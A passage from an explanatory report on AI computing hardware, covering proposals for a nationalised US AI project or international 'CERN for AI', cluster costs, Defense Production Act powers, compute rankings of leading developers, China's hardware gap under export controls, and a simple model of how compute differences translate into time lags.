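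Some writers want public ownership for other reasons. The journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks AI companies are dangerous and are becoming part of the security state, so the government should seize them without bailing out their owners (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) supports nationalizing only companies that investors abandon. It argues that the leading models are nearly interchangeable and that free competitors are just months behind, so development costs are hard to recover.

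Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic would not give the government all the hardware they use, because they rent some of it from cloud companies. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene, and Amazon owns a campus that Anthropic uses. The government would get the models, staff and rental contracts, but it would need the cloud companies' cooperation to gather the hardware in one project.

#### A "CERN for AI"

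The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. A "CERN for AI" would do the same for AI computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a possible alternative to large company or national projects. The case for it is strongest if every additional frontier developer creates large safety and security risks, because one shared laboratory would then be safer than several competing ones.

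Such a laboratory could give computing time to any large research project, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study how to control AI systems. It would need to match the largest company sites only if it trained frontier models.

Europe's planned gigafactories suggest what a group of governments could afford. The seven sites would cost €30 billion and hold about 700,000 chips. If these were NVIDIA Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, together they would equal 1.75 million H100s, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in late 2026. But the chips would be split among the seven sites, and companies will have built larger sites by the time the gigafactories open. A joint laboratory that included the United States could draw on far more hardware, since about three-quarters of the world's AI computing is there.

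#### Moving chips to the leading company

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the US government supports the leading company, called OpenBrain, instead of building its own laboratory. In August 2027, White House officials draw up a plan to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens its lead. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for its Chinese rival.

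The transfer would multiply the leader's computing by 2.5. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company's computing will grow 3.4-fold a year even without it, so the transfer would equal about nine months of ordinary growth. The government could do it only once, because few large American data centres would be left to take.

### What public and company machines cost

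The table compares the cost of existing machines with larger programmes. The figure for Colossus 2 is a rough estimate, explained below.

| Machine or programme | Cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | $600 million | Hardware |
| El Capitan | $600 million | Hardware |
| First Colossus, March 2025 | $7 billion | Hardware |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | $30–50 billion | Hardware and buildings |
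| Seven EU gigafactories | €30 billion | Planned sites |
| US project at Apollo's peak share of GDP | $244 billion a year | Hardware and other costs |
| Largest US technology companies, 2026 | $670 billion | AI data centres |

At Dean's forecast total cost of $20,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents would cost about $30 billion. OpenAI's commitments imply a higher price. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, or $47 billion per gigawatt. At Dean's figure of 700 watts per H100-equivalent, that is $33,000 each, or $48 billion for a site the size of Colossus 2. By either estimate, Colossus 2 cost at least 50 times as much as Frontier or El Capitan.

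Public machines are smaller because governments have spent much less on them, not because they paid more for the same computing. Among public machines, Frontier cost about $41,000 per H100-equivalent at 16-bit precision and El Capitan only about $14,000, compared with about $35,000 for xAI's first Colossus.

### How large a US project could become

Berg and Ho assumed that the US government starts the project, that it pools private computing, and that total spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Those peaks were 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year when they wrote in July 2025. They weren't recommending or predicting such a project.

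#### From money to chips

Their first calculation assumes three years of spending at the Apollo level. Hardware takes 80% of the money, and each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision, so the total is:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s

That equals about 17 million H100s. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, and a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation gives:

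1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The second calculation starts from NVIDIA's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that AI hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion, and that buyers there would add about $230 billion a year. If the project pooled most of this hardware, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents:

27 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP

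This is close to their main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the compute used for Grok 4. Their higher figure at this step, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would require about 65% utilisation, well above the usual range.

Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by the end of the decade. A national project could therefore make runs of roughly this size possible at least two years sooner.

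#### Prices and company spending in 2026

The assumed prices look high. They imply a total cost of about $43,000 per H100-equivalent in the second year, while OpenAI's commitments imply $33,000 and Dean's forecast for 2026 is $20,000. If Dean is right about all three years, the same budget would buy 38 million H100-equivalents instead of 17 million.

But Berg and Ho's comparison with company spending is now out of date. In 2025, an Apollo-sized budget roughly matched what they expected American buyers to spend on NVIDIA's AI hardware. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of GDP. Apollo's peak share of GDP would cover little more than a third of that.

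One year's budget would still buy 7–12 million H100-equivalents at 2026 prices, at least four times as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is also 30–50% of the 25 million that Dean expected the world to produce in 2026, and companies had already ordered many of those chips. To get that many quickly, the government would have to outbid the companies or have its orders filled before theirs.

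#### Power

The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for all 27 million H100-equivalents is probably much too low. Berg and Ho start with a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10.2 kilowatts. With 10% added for cooling and other overheads, each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts:

27 million × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 38 gigawatts

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, but that explains only part of the difference between 38 and 7.4 gigawatts. The rest appears to come from multiplying the power by the 40% utilisation, as if chips used no electricity while waiting for data. Without that step, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts. Dean's forecasts of 550–750 watts per H100-equivalent give a similar total of 15–20 gigawatts.

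Berg and Ho thought 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply the whole project, perhaps in one place. But at 18.5 gigawatts, the project would need about twice that and would almost certainly have to use many existing sites. They also suggested taking electricity from nearby power plants, which would be much harder at this scale.

#### How much of the hardware one run could use

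Pooling 27 million H100-equivalents would take chips away from most other AI work in the country, including services that businesses and hospitals may rely on. Epoch AI's earlier study assumed that a single company could get 10–40% of the available chips. A national project with 40% of the 27 million would have about 11 million H100-equivalents and could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

Epoch AI estimated that moving data between chips limits a training run to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is even lower, at a tenth of Berg and Ho's figure. The project could still use its other chips for experiments and for running finished models, so it could have a large lead in hardware without doing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

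### Why pooled chips are not at once one cluster

A government order could, within a day, change who controls a million chips, but the chips would still be in different places, on networks built for different owners. Ordinary training methods would not work across these sites unless they were already connected by enough fibre.

The chips would also be a mix of TPUs, Trainium and several generations of NVIDIA GPUs. *AI 2027* describes a similar problem for its fictional Chinese project and explains in its notes that mixed chips make training code slower and more likely to fail.

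The project could use the extra sites almost immediately for small experiments and reinforcement learning attempts. A much larger training run would take longer to start, and Berg and Ho say the trial runs before it are one reason their 2027 date could slip.

### What the US government could compel

The government has four main legal routes to more hardware.

| Route | What it could provide | Main limit |
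|---|---|---|
| Appropriation by Congress | Money for chips, buildings and staff | Companies don't have to sell |
| Voluntary contracts | Computing time, staff and existing sites | Any company can refuse |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, and some control over supplies | Courts might not allow a complete takeover |
| A new nationalisation law | Ownership of companies or data centres | Congress has to pass it, and owners are due compensation |

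The government already uses the first two for its supercomputers and its partnerships with chip makers. Incentives such as electricity and faster permits could bring in many more companies without a legal fight.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main source of compulsory powers. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work. The president can also direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use these powers to claim so much computing that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would have much the same effect as nationalisation, but lawyers disagree about whether the president could do it without Congress or the courts.

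Giving priority to a government order for new chips is close to the DPA's ordinary use. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for its supplies, and officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Making a cloud company rent its data centres to the government would be a larger step, and giving them permanently to a competitor, as in *AI 2027*, would be harder still. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. *AI 2027* acknowledges in its notes that a transfer would be a "political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted.

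Presidents have used the Defense Production Act more and more broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general economic tool. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to require safety test results from AI developers (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This requirement gave the government information about the models but no computing power.

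The Trump administration has gone further in its threats. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if it refused, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026). In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* covered a *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders had considered using the act to pressure NVIDIA's board. The Pentagon denied that its leaders had proposed this. An official said the act could force NVIDIA to shift production to less profitable military projects, though it doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. A national AI project would need the same power over production to get its chips first.

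### Arguments for and against one project

#### Speed and competition

Supporters' clearest argument is speed. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times the computing it would otherwise have, advancing scaling by about a year. New government money would add to that.

Opponents think a project would lose more from ending competition than it gained in hardware. In *AI 2027*, the president's advisers warn that nationalising the leader would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) places such proposals in a long history of calls for central control over new technologies. Several companies can try different methods at once, but a single project that chose a poor method would have no rival whose results could reveal the mistake.

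A government could keep competing teams inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this for safety research, with a separate team for each approach. But the teams would all get their chips from the same leaders, and if those leaders rejected a researcher's idea, the researcher would have nowhere else to take it. The argument that pooling hardware speeds up progress is therefore strongest for a short project with a clear goal, because pooling brings a one-time gain while the harm from lost competition grows every year.

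#### Security

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may need state help to protect their models from determined foreign governments. A single government project would have fewer copies of the most valuable models to protect, and could require security clearances and guarded buildings.

But the government can help companies without merging them, by making strict security a condition of its contracts, as it does with weapons manufacturers. A single project would also be a more valuable target, since one successful theft could give a foreign government everything.

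#### Public control and concentrated power

The heads of a few companies, whom voters can't remove, now decide when to train and release models that could affect millions of people. The leaders of a public project would at least answer to elected officials.

Gibbons shares the concern about company leaders and compares their position with the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. But a national project could also put the most capable AI under one person's control. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs. The proposal also includes fixed danger thresholds at which work would pause and protected channels for staff who disagree.

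These safeguards would have to exist before the project became powerful. A president who assembled the hardware through emergency powers could avoid asking Congress for a new law, leaving Congress less opportunity to insist on a board. Funding the project through an ordinary appropriation would be slower but would give lawmakers much more influence over the rules.

#### The international race

The commission that proposed a national project wanted the United States to get AGI before China. Critics worry that an openly declared race would push China to pool its own chips, steal models or threaten the American project. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for sabotage and military action, and keeping the option to stop if the AI proves too hard to control.

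Supporters can reply that the race is already under way and that a single project would be easier to pause than five competing companies. But pausing would be easier only if the project's leaders were willing to do it, which is doubtful when its official purpose is to win. The hardware plan also depends on Taiwan, which makes most of the chips for American AI. A war over the island could cut off the supply just as the project was trying to expand.

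An international laboratory would do more to ease the AI race if the main rivals joined, but those countries also have the most reason to keep their best chips and methods to themselves. A laboratory of close allies would be easier to set up, but China might see it as much like an American national project.

### What the US government did in 2026

The administration sought more influence over AI companies in 2026 but did not combine their hardware. In June, President Trump suggested that the public could become partners in the companies, an idea similar to one from Senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A partial stake could give the public some of the profits without combining any clusters. The same month, Trump used the Defense Production Act for munitions and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production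 act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*), not for AI computing.

In September the White House presented an executive order and an agreement with AI companies. The vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). The force is a coordinating group led by four officials, with no budget or legal powers of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of the four, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

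Companies have given the government some computing voluntarily. In October, NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Even if the whole pledge went to computing, at $2.10 per chip-hour it would pay for about 130,000 H100s for a year, or 9% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

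The September agreement is one page long and has no penalties or deadlines. Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, according to Stan. Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the largest sites that a national project would need, attended the meeting but declined to sign.

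## Does the developer with the most hardware reach advanced capabilities first?

The developer with the most hardware does not reliably reach advanced capabilities first. Hardware largely determines which developers are in the leading group, but not which of them is ahead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably used more AI computing than any other developer, and a year later they had the strongest public models. But in early December 2026, Anthropic had the top score on one widely used index, even though it had started the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing. Chinese developers have much less hardware than American ones and have trailed them by about seven months on average.

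### How hardware and success feed each other

More chips let a developer train a larger model, run more experiments before training it, and serve more users. Those users bring in revenue, which the developer can spend on more chips. The experiments may matter most, since they use much more of a developer's research computing than final training runs do.

Success also brings a developer more hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the start of 2026, $30 billion three months later and nearly $45 billion by May. In April and May, Anthropic signed large new computing deals with Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. In the second quarter, it spent $5.6 billion on computing and earned $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

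Anthropic has much of its hardware because its earlier models sold well. If the developer with the best model also has the most chips, that alone doesn't show that having more chips made the model better.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total, largely because it designs its own chips.

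Hardware owners use only part of their computing power to develop leading models. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

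| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, plus some rented |
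| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own sites |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, and perhaps 16 million of those were running, so the five used a little under 40% of the running total. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

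The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing may rise quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

### Renting from a rival

Developers can use hardware they don't own. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies later gave in their stock market filings.

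| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total cost | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | three months after the start | January or March 2027, depending on the agreement |
| Notice period for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, which works out to roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. That is two and a half times the $2.10 that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, though some of these chips are much faster than an H100. At the October rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, well above its entire computing bill for the second quarter of 2026.

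SpaceX had its own reasons to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays and mismatched chips caused trouble when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX kept enough of Colossus 2 to train its next model there, according to its May filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). It also rents chips to a smaller developer, Reflection AI, for $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

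Anthropic has an even longer agreement with Amazon, committing more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. By April 2026, it was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Amazon built its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has said the company may use the whole site as a single system, according to *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*. A developer can therefore use one of the largest AI sites in the world without owning it.

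Renting hardware carries risks for a developer, however. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply it and compete with it, so they might put their own needs first or learn about its plans. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could end its agreements with Anthropic in the first half of 2027, possibly before Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready.

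SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue by ending them. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX has told regulators that it could easily find other customers because AI computing is scarce. If that is right, the shortage gives owners more power over the developers that rent from them.

Anthropic is trying to become less dependent by leasing data centres that outside partners will run for it, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. This creates a different risk. If demand for its models fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the hardware, because it can't cancel most of its computing commitments. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put its commitments at $518 billion.

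### Did the largest users of hardware lead?

Having the largest site is a poor guide to having the best model. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus became the largest AI data centre in February 2026, with 490,000 H100-equivalents, and regained that position in late May, with 760,000. But the strongest public models of December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The title of largest site changed hands five times between June 2025 and May 2026, and most holders kept it for about two months or less. Preparing, training and testing a frontier model usually takes longer. Meta also made frontier AI a priority only in late 2025, so it may not have had time to benefit from its new hardware.

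Amazon also owns a lot of hardware but doesn't have a leading model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo scored 323. Amazon owns far more hardware than Moonshot, but it rents much of it to others and may have used little of it for Ergo.

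Total computing in use is a better guide to model strength than ownership or site size. The three developers that used the most at the end of 2025 had the three strongest models a year later. Choosing three of the five developers at random would give that result one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive, not strong. The ranges for Anthropic and Meta also overlap so much that Meta may have been third in computing used.

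Among the top three developers, the ranking did not match the amount of hardware each had. In April 2026, according to GeekWire, OpenAI said Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute". By December, Anthropic had the top score on the Progress Index. OpenAI may still have been partly right, because Anthropic spent the intervening months buying as much computing capacity as it could.

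### How much progress comes from better methods

Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. But they found that most of the improvement in performance over that period came from using more computing.

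Chips also give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Together, the two trends would make the cost of training a model to a fixed level fall by a factor of about 3.7 a year:

2.8 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7

A developer that waits a year could therefore match today's leading model for a little over a quarter of the cost, if these trends continue and it can use the same methods.

Hardware and methods are hard to separate, because some methods work best at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements in small models and found that they explained only a small part of the estimated gain in efficiency. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing, so a developer with little hardware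 would have gained much less from the switch.

#### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of better methods making up for limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

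6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a twelfth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. General progress at the 2024 study's rate would have cut the compute needed by only about a third in five months, so DeepSeek must have used its chips unusually well or Meta must have used its own poorly. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them.

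The figure of 2,048 chips covers only DeepSeek's final training run. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 12–23% of spending on research computing. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research as a whole used four to eight times as much computing as the final run.

#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are a more recent example. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

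The 8 extra points should not all be credited to a better method, because reasoning models also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning and for their long answers, and developers may have put less effort into other kinds of models. But a developer with many chips and no reasoning method would have fallen behind. OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model, also took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model.

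### Researchers without large clusters

Academia's share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Besiroglu and colleagues. Academics increasingly studied models that companies had trained. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that universities would also play a smaller part in checking influential models for problems.

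Public machines have fallen further behind companies' since 2023, but researchers can still develop important methods without a large cluster. A team based mainly at Stanford University developed FlashAttention, the software that made training on Frontier up to 30% faster, and developers now use it widely to train large models. Companies with the most chips gain the most from such improvements, since a 30% increase in speed adds far more computing capacity to a million chips than to a thousand.

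Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also partly make up for a developer's lack of hardware. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at 8 bits each. Fitting them in memory takes at least 14 H100s, which many universities can afford, while training such a model takes thousands of chips.

There is much less evidence on the effects of grants of machine time. A large enough grant clearly affects what a team can build, since the Swiss researchers could not have trained Apertus without Alps. It is harder to tell whether grants lead to discoveries that wouldn't have happened otherwise, because strong teams are more likely to win grants. For 2026, 75 teams won INCITE time and 68 didn't. One good test would be to follow the teams that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost, and compare what they discover.

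### China's hardware gap

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips there, so they worked it out from satellite images and sales figures:

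1. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They left out one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI servers. The remaining four could support 286 megawatts.
2. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured blurs around moving fans. Three of the four appeared to be running by August 2026.
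3. They reduced the total because only about 76% of the area's server racks were reportedly occupied. This left 170 megawatts for the three running buildings.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings held, assuming four months between sale and use. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones.

Horinger's total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's total, assuming Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million, or about 5.5% using the late-2026 estimate of 1.475 million.

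Horinger is also expensive for its computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. That is more than twice the $33,000 implied by OpenAI's commitments. The site should grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

#### What export controls have done

US export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips and to the equipment for making them. They are a major reason Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than NVIDIA's. One of the main shortages is in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte:

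73 × 3 ≈ 220

By this measure, NVIDIA's output of AI computing is about 220 times Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei should have more memory, but NVIDIA's chips should be even further ahead of Huawei's. The two ratios would then be 11 and 9, and NVIDIA's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because Chinese developers have other sources of computing. According to Epoch AI, they bought Western chips when they could and still prefer them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. They can also rent advanced chips through cloud companies. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the US has set no limit on how much each customer can rent, and nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know the total.

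Training on Chinese chips may also be getting easier. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of these chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the export controls should stay. It calculates that selling China three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would equal 37 sites like Horinger in peak speed.

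The controls have clearly reduced China's hardware, but their effect on who leads is less certain. According to Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. However, the main controls began in 2022, so the index has no period before them for comparison. Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

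### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on which models and abilities researchers compare. Raschka counts back from the release of an open-weight model's parameters to the release of the first public closed model with the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses its own set of benchmarks. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

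| Followers | Measure | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Government benchmarks | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
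| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Progress Index | 6 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |

These figures aren't independent, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They may also be too low, since leading companies often have stronger unreleased models. A follower can be close in one area and far behind in another. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its parameters became public. But the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest leading models at cyber tasks.

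Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, reports that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small difference in scores can correspond to several months of progress. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores only 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic had reached Kimi's level three months earlier.

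#### How much time extra hardware buys

A simple model turns a difference in hardware into a difference in time. Suppose a leader has *R* times as much computing as a follower, everyone's computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, and better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of *m* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when its growth and the better methods have together made up for the factor of *R*:

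(*g* × *m*)ᵗ = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* ÷ ln(*g* × *m*)

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 study of methods gives *m* = 2.8. With those values, the model gives the following lags.

| Comparison | *R* | Lag from the model | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, computing in use, end of 2025 | 1.5 | 2 months | Anthropic led one index in December 2026 |
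| United States and China, total AI computing, March 2025 | 5 | 8 months | 7 months on average |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, 2026 | 14 | 13 months | 7 months on average |
| Grok 4 and Apertus, training compute, 2025 | 74 | 21 months | not measured |

OpenAI's extra hardware gave it an advantage of only about two months. A better method, a failed training run or the timing of a release could easily outweigh that, which helps explain why hardware didn't decide the order among the leaders. The estimated lag between the United States and China is close to the observed one, though the inputs are too rough for this to be strong evidence. Comparing Colossus 2 with Horinger gives a lag that is much too long, probably because Chinese developers use many sites and foreign chips, and American developers don't use a whole site for one training run.

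In the model, everyone gets better methods at the same time. A developer that kept an important method secret would have a larger lead than its hardware alone would give it. So would one that used its chips to run AI systems that discovered better methods faster than its rivals could. A follower could catch up sooner by learning from the leader's published work or training on the answers of the leader's AI systems.

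A hardware lead would also last longer if computing grew more slowly. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow within a few years, because the leading developers are increasing their computing faster than the industry as a whole can. If everyone's computing only doubled each year, a fivefold advantage would amount to a lead of 11 months instead of eight.
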